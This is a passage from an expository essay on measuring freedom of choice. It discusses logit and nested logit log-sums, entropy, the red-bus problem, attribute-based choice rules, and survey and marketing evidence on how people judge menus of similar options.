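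When options differ in value, the log-sum no longer agrees with counting. It still ranks menus by a sum of fixed weights, e^V for each option, because taking the logarithm doesn't change their order. No such ranking can put a train and a car above both two cars and two trains.

The bonus for extra options also depends on how much the analyst knows about people's tastes. In the more general model, n equal options are worth V + (ln n)/σ, where σ is larger when unobserved tastes vary less. If a better survey explains more of people's tastes, the random term varies less and the bonus shrinks. In the limit, when no unobserved variation remains, the log-sum becomes indirect utility. The bonus therefore partly reflects the analyst's ignorance, which is unrelated to how free the travellers are.

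### Entropy as freedom of choice

Some transport researchers have nonetheless interpreted the bonus as freedom. Sven Erlander connected the two subjects in *Welfare, freedom of choice and composite utility in the logit model* (2005). In the chapter *Welfare, Benefit and Freedom of Choice* (2010), he measured "revealed freedom of choice" by the entropy of the choices in a sample, then subtracted expected cost to get a measure of welfare.

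Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of people choosing option i. It is zero when everyone makes the same choice and highest when choices are spread evenly. For the logit model,

ln Σ e^(Vᵢ) = Σ pᵢVᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The first term on the right is the average value of what people choose, and the second is entropy. With n equal options, the entropy is ln n.

This division seems to answer Carter's complaint about mixing the amount of freedom with its value. A menu with one option has zero entropy however good the option is, so no-choice indifference holds. But entropy doesn't completely separate amount from value. Suppose a car and a train both have a value of 0, and the train then improves to 2. The log-sum rises from 0.69 to 2.13, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.37 because most people now take the train. Measured by entropy, their freedom has fallen by almost half, although nobody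 has lost an option.

Entropy also doesn't account for how similar the options are. Two equally popular cars have the same entropy as an equally popular car and train. Repainting can raise entropy even if we use observed choices instead of the logit model's predictions. Suppose half of a town's travellers drive, half take the bus, and nobody switches after the company repaints half its buses. If the survey records colour, the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.04, but it stays at 0.69 if the survey records only "bus". The town's measured freedom therefore depends on whether the survey records colour.

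### Putting similar options in one nest

The nested logit model, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and McFadden developed in the 1970s, allows tastes for similar options to be correlated. The analyst groups the options into nests and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, tastes for the options in a nest are independent, as in the ordinary logit. As λ approaches 0, they become almost perfectly correlated, so someone who likes one bus also likes the other.

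Two buses with the same value V contribute

(e^(V/λ) + e^(V/λ))^λ = 2^λ × e^V

to the sum inside the logarithm. When λ is 1, this is twice the contribution of one bus. As λ falls to 0, 2^λ falls to 1 and the two buses count as one. The table gives the results for a car and two colours of bus when every V is 0. Before the repainting, half of the travellers drive and the menu is worth 0.69.

| λ | Share driving | Share taking each colour of bus | Value of the menu | Gain from repainting |
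|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 26% | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Approaching 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.69 | 0 |

*Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* interprets the bonus within a nest as the expected extra utility of being able to choose the nest's best option. For n equal options, this bonus is λ ln n. In terms of entropy, the nested model gives full weight to the spread of choices between nests and a weight of λ to the spread within a nest.

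This meets the substitution complaint whenever λ is below 1. If the two cars in the original example share a nest and the train is on its own, {red car, train} has a sum of 2 and {red car, blue car} has a smaller sum, 2^λ. Independence fails, as it should, because the red car adds more to a train than to a blue car. The padding complaint is harder to meet. With λ = 0.1, a hundred colours of car have a sum of about 1.6, still less than a car and a train. But n colours outrank a car and a train once n exceeds 2^(1/λ), which is 1,024 when λ is 0.1 but only 4 when λ is 0.5.

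The same problem remains inside each nest, where the odds between two options still don't depend on the others. Suppose a nest called "public transport" contains a tram and a red bus, equally popular. If the company repaints half of the buses blue, the tram's predicted share of the nest falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The analyst can fix this by putting the buses in a smaller nest, but only if she already knows that they belong together.

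### What λ can settle about freedom

Researchers can estimate λ from people's choices, an advantage over measures that need someone to supply distances or weights. In the bus example, the share of drivers after the repainting is 1/(1 + 2^λ). If it falls from 50% to 48%, λ is about 0.12. If it falls to 41%, λ is about 0.5, and colour evidently matters to many travellers. The estimate is a factual measure of how readily people replace one option with another. It also gives degrees of similarity, unlike the rule that counts groups of similar options.

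But the estimate of λ describes a whole population, so a low value would assign the football fan the same small gain from a second colour as everyone else. An analyst could estimate λ separately for football fans, but only if she had asked people whether they were fans.

People may also substitute between options that aren't alike. Suppose mostly the same people enjoy skiing holidays and opera festivals. When the festival sells out, many of them go skiing instead, so a model may fit the data better with both options in one nest with a low λ. That is right for predicting demand, but it would be strange to conclude that a choice between skiing and opera offers hardly more freedom than a choice between two opera festivals.

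Even if λ were estimated perfectly, the log-sum would still measure welfare, not freedom. Suppose that, for someone who is fasting, food has a V of −5 and going without has a V of 0. Removing the food lowers the log-sum by less than 0.01, although she could then no longer fast. The food adds almost nothing to the log-sum because she is so unlikely to eat it.

### Gains from new products

Economists use these models to estimate what consumers gain from new products, so the bonus for extra options can greatly affect their estimates. Amil Petrin studied the introduction of the minivan in *Quantifying the benefits of new products* (2002). In his logit estimates, the average minivan buyer gained $7,414 from a vehicle that sold for $8,722. Taken literally, this means the average buyer would have needed compensation worth 85% of the price to be as well off without minivans, even though she could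 still have bought another car.

Petrin then added data on which kinds of household buy which kinds of vehicle. The models without these data estimated much larger gains. He attributes the difference mainly to the random taste term, on which those models depended heavily. With household data, an analyst can see that large families favour roomy vehicles, and infer that without the minivan such a family would have bought another roomy vehicle. The family's loss is then the difference in value between the two vehicles, not the loss of an independent draw of the taste term.

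A minivan differs from other cars in more than color, and nobody knows the true gain, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the excess came from treating similar vehicles as unrelated. The comparison does show that the term that gives value to a repainted bus can dominate a serious estimate.

In a simulation, the researcher generates the data and therefore knows the true gain from an additional product. *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete-Choice Models* (Ackerberg and Rysman, 2005) uses simulations and finds that the standard models can give biased estimates of this gain. It attributes the bias to strong assumptions about how the space of unobserved characteristics changes with the number of products. The criticism applies to the nested logit and to models in which tastes for observed features vary from person to person.

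One could loosen the assumption by letting products crowd each other, so that every option's value falls by γ ln n when there are n options. Then n equal options are worth V + (1 − γ) ln n, and the bonus disappears when γ = 1. This could correct the average gain from a new product. But the correction doesn't depend on how similar the products are, so adding a red car to a choice set would still add as much value when the existing option is a blue car as when it is a train.

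### Finding duplicates in people's choices

The nested logit requires the analyst to decide which options belong together. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) try to infer the grouping from choices as well. They call two sets of options duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else. A red bus and a yellow bus are duplicates for a person, whether or not they look alike, if swapping them doesn't change how often she takes the train or any other option.

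The attribute rule describes choice in two steps. The person first picks an attribute available on the menu, with probability proportional to its weight, and then picks among the options that have it. In a version of Debreu's example, the options are a train and buses in three colours, with a weight of 3 for "bus" and 2 for "train". When the menu has the train and only one bus, the person takes the bus with probability 0.6. When all four options are available, the probability of taking a bus is still 0.6, or 0.2 for each colour, and the probability of taking the train is still 0.4.

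Options can also partly overlap. Suppose one airline flies to two destinations, and two smaller airlines each fly to a different one of them. A traveller is equally likely to want either destination and doesn't care which airline she flies. Offered the large airline and one small one, she chooses the large one with probability 3/4, since she always takes it when she wants the destination the small one doesn't serve, and half the time otherwise. With all three available, she takes the large airline with probability 1/2, whereas Luce's axiom would require 3/5. The two small airlines together duplicate the large one, although neither does on its own.

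Gul and colleagues prove that, when there is a wide enough variety of options and menus, the attribute rule is the only one that satisfies two conditions:

- Elimination of duplicates: adding a duplicate of something already on the menu doesn't change the probability of choosing options that don't overlap with it.
- Weak independence: the comparison between two sets of options doesn't depend on which other options they compete with, as long as those others don't overlap with either set.

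The choices then determine the attributes, and their weights up to a common multiple. These weights can be used in Nehring and Puppe's measure, which scores a menu by the total weight of its attributes, because the same total is the denominator in the first step of the attribute rule. With the weights above, a bus and a train score 5, two buses 3 and two trains 2. Both comparisons are correct, without anyone having to decide in advance that colour doesn't matter.

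However, these weights measure how attractive the attributes are, so a bus alone scores 3 and a train alone scores 2. This violates no-choice indifference, and anyone who wants to keep that principle must adjust the weights that the choices revealed. The theorem also requires a variety of options that Gul and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. With fewer options, several sets of attributes may fit the same choices.

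Options that are not alike can still be duplicates. Suppose a traveller can buy either a car or a pass for buses, trams and ferries. A shop then offers a second pass, for buses and trams only. The second pass covers nothing that the first doesn't, so the version of the rule for choices made in stages implies that she is still just as likely to buy the car.

Later work proposes simpler solutions. In *The Luce model with replicas*, Faro (2023) adds "replicas" to Luce's model. The resulting model avoids the bus problem and, he argues, is more parsimonious than its rivals. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) combines a fast system that follows Luce's rule with a slower system that has definite preferences. Adding a blue bus can then raise the odds of taking the train over either bus, while the two buses remain equally likely.

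Software that chooses from a list has the same problem, because it usually turns scores into probabilities with the softmax, which is Luce's formula. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) discounts options whose internal representations are similar, and proves that exact copies then do not change the other options' probabilities. A red bus and a blue bus count as exact copies only if the software represents them identically.

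Random utility models, which include the logit, the nested logit and the attribute rule, cannot explain some effects of near-duplicates, because in these models a new option can never make an existing one more popular. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which people chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% chose the pen. When another group could also choose a less attractive pen, only 2% took it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%. Anyone who inferred the nice pen's value from these choices would conclude that it had gone up, although neither the pen nor the $6 had changed.

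## How people judge menus of similar options

Choice data can show which options people treat as substitutes, but not how much freedom they think a menu offers. For *Freedom counts* (2025), Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues asked 4,902 people directly, in a March 2021 survey covering Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

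### Adding a similar hospital

Respondents read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two men alike in every respect who each need a low-risk operation and four days' recovery in hospital. Their insurance plans give them different hospitals to choose from. All the hospitals are equally good at surgery, but an independent agency has rated each one out of 100 for its staff other than doctors and for its comfort. A hospital rated 80/75 scores 80 for staff and 75 for comfort.

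For each of 15 pairs of menus, respondents said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and, all things considered, which man had the better plan. They could also answer that the men were equally free or the plans equally good. The table covers five pairs in which one man can choose between two hospitals and the other has the same two plus a third.

| Hospitals both men have | Third hospital | Larger menu offers more freedom | Larger menu is the better plan |
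|---|---|---|---|
| 69/91, 71/89 | 70/90 | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | 80/75 | 75.3% | 59.5% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | 68/88 | 66.9% | 40.7% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | 60/60 | 63.9% | 35.6% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | 20/30 | 55.2% | 24.6% |

Most respondents (72.9%) thought that a third hospital almost identical to the first two added freedom, and only slightly more (75.3%) thought so when it was clearly different. Quality made much more difference. The share fell to 55.2% when the third hospital was terrible, though that is still a majority saying that a hospital nobody would choose added some freedom. Two-thirds thought that the 68/88 hospital added freedom, although it was slightly worse than what was already available, like Sen's car with the defective gearbox.

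Similarity mattered more when people judged the plans as a whole, where the gap was 7.3 points. Some of them may have judged the larger plan better because they thought 80/75 was the best hospital on the menu. To exclude them, we can look only at respondents who saw more freedom in one menu although its best hospital was no better than the other's. Of these, 62.5% called the freer menu the better plan when the third hospital was similar, and 69.0% when it was different. This gap of 6.5 points is only slightly smaller, though the two groups do not contain exactly the same people.

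Ferreira and colleagues take answers like these as a sign that people value freedom for its own sake. Over all 15 pairs, respondents gave such an answer in 48% of the cases where they could have, and 85% of those who had the chance did so at least once. Gustafsson's conclusion that freedom of choice has only instrumental value is therefore not the common view, at least when people judge menus for others. People may judge menus differently when choosing for themselves. In a 2020 laboratory experiment by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, who also worked on the survey, participants valued a menu less than its best option, perhaps because they feared choosing badly.

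### Menus of equal size

The pairs in the table test whether a near-duplicate adds any freedom, not whether it adds less than a different option. Someone who thinks a second car adds a little freedom and a train adds a lot would answer "more" in both cases. Comparing menus of equal size is a better test, and three of the pairs happen to follow the steps of the argument about the cars.

| First menu | Second menu | First offers more freedom | Equal | Second offers more freedom |
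|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/80 | 70/90 | 24.2% | 65.3% | 10.5% |
| 80/80, 80/75 | 70/90, 80/75 | 21.6% | 62.6% | 15.8% |
| 80/80, 80/75, 81/91 | 70/90, 80/75, 81/91 | 15.4% | 71.5% | 13.1% |

The 80/75 hospital corresponds to the red car, because it is much more like 80/80 than like 70/90. If people judged as Pattanaik and Xu did, they should favour the second menu once both men can use it. Most respondents still judged the menus equal, and the rest more often favoured the one with the two similar hospitals.

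However, that menu was already ahead before anything was added, probably because many people think 80/80 is the better hospital. Adding 80/75 to both menus cut the lead from 13.7 points to 5.8, so the answers moved slightly in the direction of the objection. Even this change may have nothing to do with similarity. Nobody has a reason to choose 80/75 from the first menu, because the 80/80 hospital has equally good staff and more comfort, but someone who cares mostly about staff would choose 80/75 from the second.

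About two-thirds of respondents accepted no-choice indifference when neither hospital was plainly better. In the first row, where one man could use only an 80/80 hospital and the other only a 60/60 one, 55.0% still called them equally free, but 42.2% agreed with Sen that the first man had more freedom.

### Which rules the answers fit

Ferreira and colleagues compared each person's answers with the predictions of 23 rules and picked the rule most likely to have produced them, allowing for some random errors. When judging freedom, 68% of people fitted a rule based mainly on the size of the menu. This includes 38% who only counted the options, 8% who fitted a weaker rule that extra options never reduce freedom, and 20% who counted first and used quality to break ties. Another 11% went by the best hospital and 3% by potential preferences. When the same people judged the plans as a whole, only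 16% fitted a size-based rule, and 37% went by the best hospital. Size-based rules were the most common for freedom in every country, from 57% of people in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal, after adjusting for differences such as age and education.

Another size-based rule, which Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000, counts groups of similar options. Subtracting the other shares from the total leaves about 2% of respondents for this rule, or roughly 3% at most after allowing for rounding.

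The figure is this low partly because of how the researchers defined similarity. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version with a long appendix, treats two hospitals as similar only if they are within one point of each other on both ratings. Under that definition, the rule differs from counting in just one of the 15 pairs, so only one answer can distinguish the two rules. In that pair, a hospital rated 70/90 joins two rated 69/91 and 71/89, and falls between them like the medium grey on the paint chart. Someone with a looser idea of similarity would often disagree with the researchers' version of the rule.

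A looser cut-off for similarity would not have made many more respondents' answers fit the rule, though. In another pair of menus, one man can choose among three hospitals (79/90, 77/91 and 80/87), while the other can use only one (81/92). If hospitals within five points of each other count as similar, each menu forms a single group, and the rule makes the two men equally free. Only 10.2% of respondents agreed, while 72.8% thought the man with three hospitals had more freedom.

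None of the 23 rules uses distances between options. Weitzman's formula, with straight-line distances between the ratings, agrees with counting in 13 of the 15 pairs, so the researchers would probably have classified anyone who followed it as a counter. It differs from counting in the last two rows of the table above, where it favours the menu with 70/90. But 85% of the people classified as counters called the two-hospital menus equally free and only 8% favoured the one with 70/90, so few of them can have been using Weitzman's formula.

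### Whether the hospitals are near-duplicates

If we consider only their ratings, two hospitals a point apart are more alike than a red car and a blue one, since hardly anyone would care about one point of comfort. But we know that the two cars differ only in colour, whereas the hospitals are separate buildings, and a respondent might imagine that one is closer to home. Ferreira and colleagues reply that being nearby would not make a 20/30 hospital worth having. That seems right, but a nearby hospital as good as the others would be very useful, so anyone who thought of this was not judging near-duplicates.

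The different hospital is also a poor match for the train. It has better staff and less comfort than the others, but the patient still spends four days in a hospital bed. Recovering at home with a visiting nurse would be a closer match. Because the contrast is so weak, we cannot infer from the 2.4-point gap how people would compare a second car with a train. The survey is better evidence against the view that near-duplicates add nothing, which Chiodo's students also rejected.

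### More freedom or more options

The survey did not define freedom of choice, so some respondents may have taken "more freedom" to mean "more options". Of the people who answered the question about freedom first, 42% counted options, compared with 34% of those who first had to say which hospital was best. Thinking about quality apparently led some people to understand freedom differently. The fastest quarter of respondents were the least likely to count, so counting was not just a way to finish quickly.

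Respondents had ratings for every hospital, and in ten of the pairs they could easily tell which one the men would prefer. When the researchers used only those ten pairs, 63% of people still fitted a size-based rule. Ferreira and colleagues say their results are consistent with Foster's remark that counting is natural when we know nothing about a person's preferences, but that remark does not explain why people counted when they had this information.

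The number of options matters much less when people judge variety, a related question that marketing researchers have studied. For *Assortment Variety*, Van Herpen and Pieters (2000) showed 62 Dutch students 12 assortments of an invented product called a "jinko". Jinkos came in four colours, four shapes and four brand names, and each assortment contained 8 or 16 of them. In some assortments, each colour always came with the same shape and name, so even 16 jinkos included only four distinct products. The students rated how varied, diverse and monotonous each assortment was.

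The number of jinkos explained only 3.4% of the variation in perceived variety, while a model based on the number of features that differed between each pair explained 43.1%. The best predictors were how evenly the jinkos were spread over the colours, shapes and names, and how freely these features were combined. Adding the number of jinkos or the differences between pairs to a model with these two measures did not significantly improve it. Assortment size explained so little partly because the assortments came in only two sizes but differed greatly in how repetitive they were. Still, doubling an assortment by adding copies did not make it seem much more varied.

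In a separate test with 3,000 randomly generated assortments, van Herpen and Pieters found a correlation of 0.99 between the number of products and the sum of the differences between all pairs. Adding up differences is therefore close to counting products, at least for random assortments, which is further evidence that near-duplicates can easily raise the total.

Hoch, Bradlow and Wansink had earlier found, in *The Variety of an Assortment* (1999), that differences between products strongly affect perceived variety, but with diminishing returns. Two products that differ in three ways add less than three times as much perceived variety as two that differ in one. In their *Rejoinder* (2002), they argued that van Herpen and Pieters's measures are closely related to their own. Both sides agree that differences matter but disagree about how best to measure them.

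These students and the survey's respondents may not really disagree. *What Drives Perceived Variety*, from the Academy of Marketing Science, summarises Victor Mejía's 2025 meta-analysis of dozens of experiments, which distinguishes how many items people think there are from how different the items seem. The two do not rise and fall together. An extra item is also easier to notice in a small assortment, so a third hospital stands out when there were only two. The word "freedom" may have led people to focus on the number of hospitals, while "variety" led the students to focus on the differences between jinkos. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions about the same menus.

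### What popular judgement can settle

Ferreira and colleagues argue that popular judgements bear on whether a ranking of menus is politically feasible and democratically desirable, though they do not claim that a majority can decide how we ought to rank menus. Suppose a health service closes one of three similar hospitals and reports, by counting groups of similar options, that patients are as free to choose as before. Judging by the survey, roughly three-quarters of the public would disagree.

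Popular judgement also matters because the objection to counting relies on it. Pattanaik and Xu expected readers to agree, without a derivation, that a train and a car offer more freedom than two cars. If readers' intuitions are evidence, so are those of the survey's 4,902 respondents. But intuitions are better evidence when people have seen what follows from them. The survey's largest menu had three hospitals, and nobody had to consider a case like the hundred shades of car. Some of the 38% who judged freedom by counting options might have changed their minds if they had.

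The experiments on variety give another reason not to base a measure of freedom directly on people's answers. Hoch and his co-authors found that perceived variety depends partly on which products stand next to each other, and that tidying a display can raise or lower it. Rearranging a shop's shelves may therefore change how much choice customers think they have, even though they can still buy the same things.
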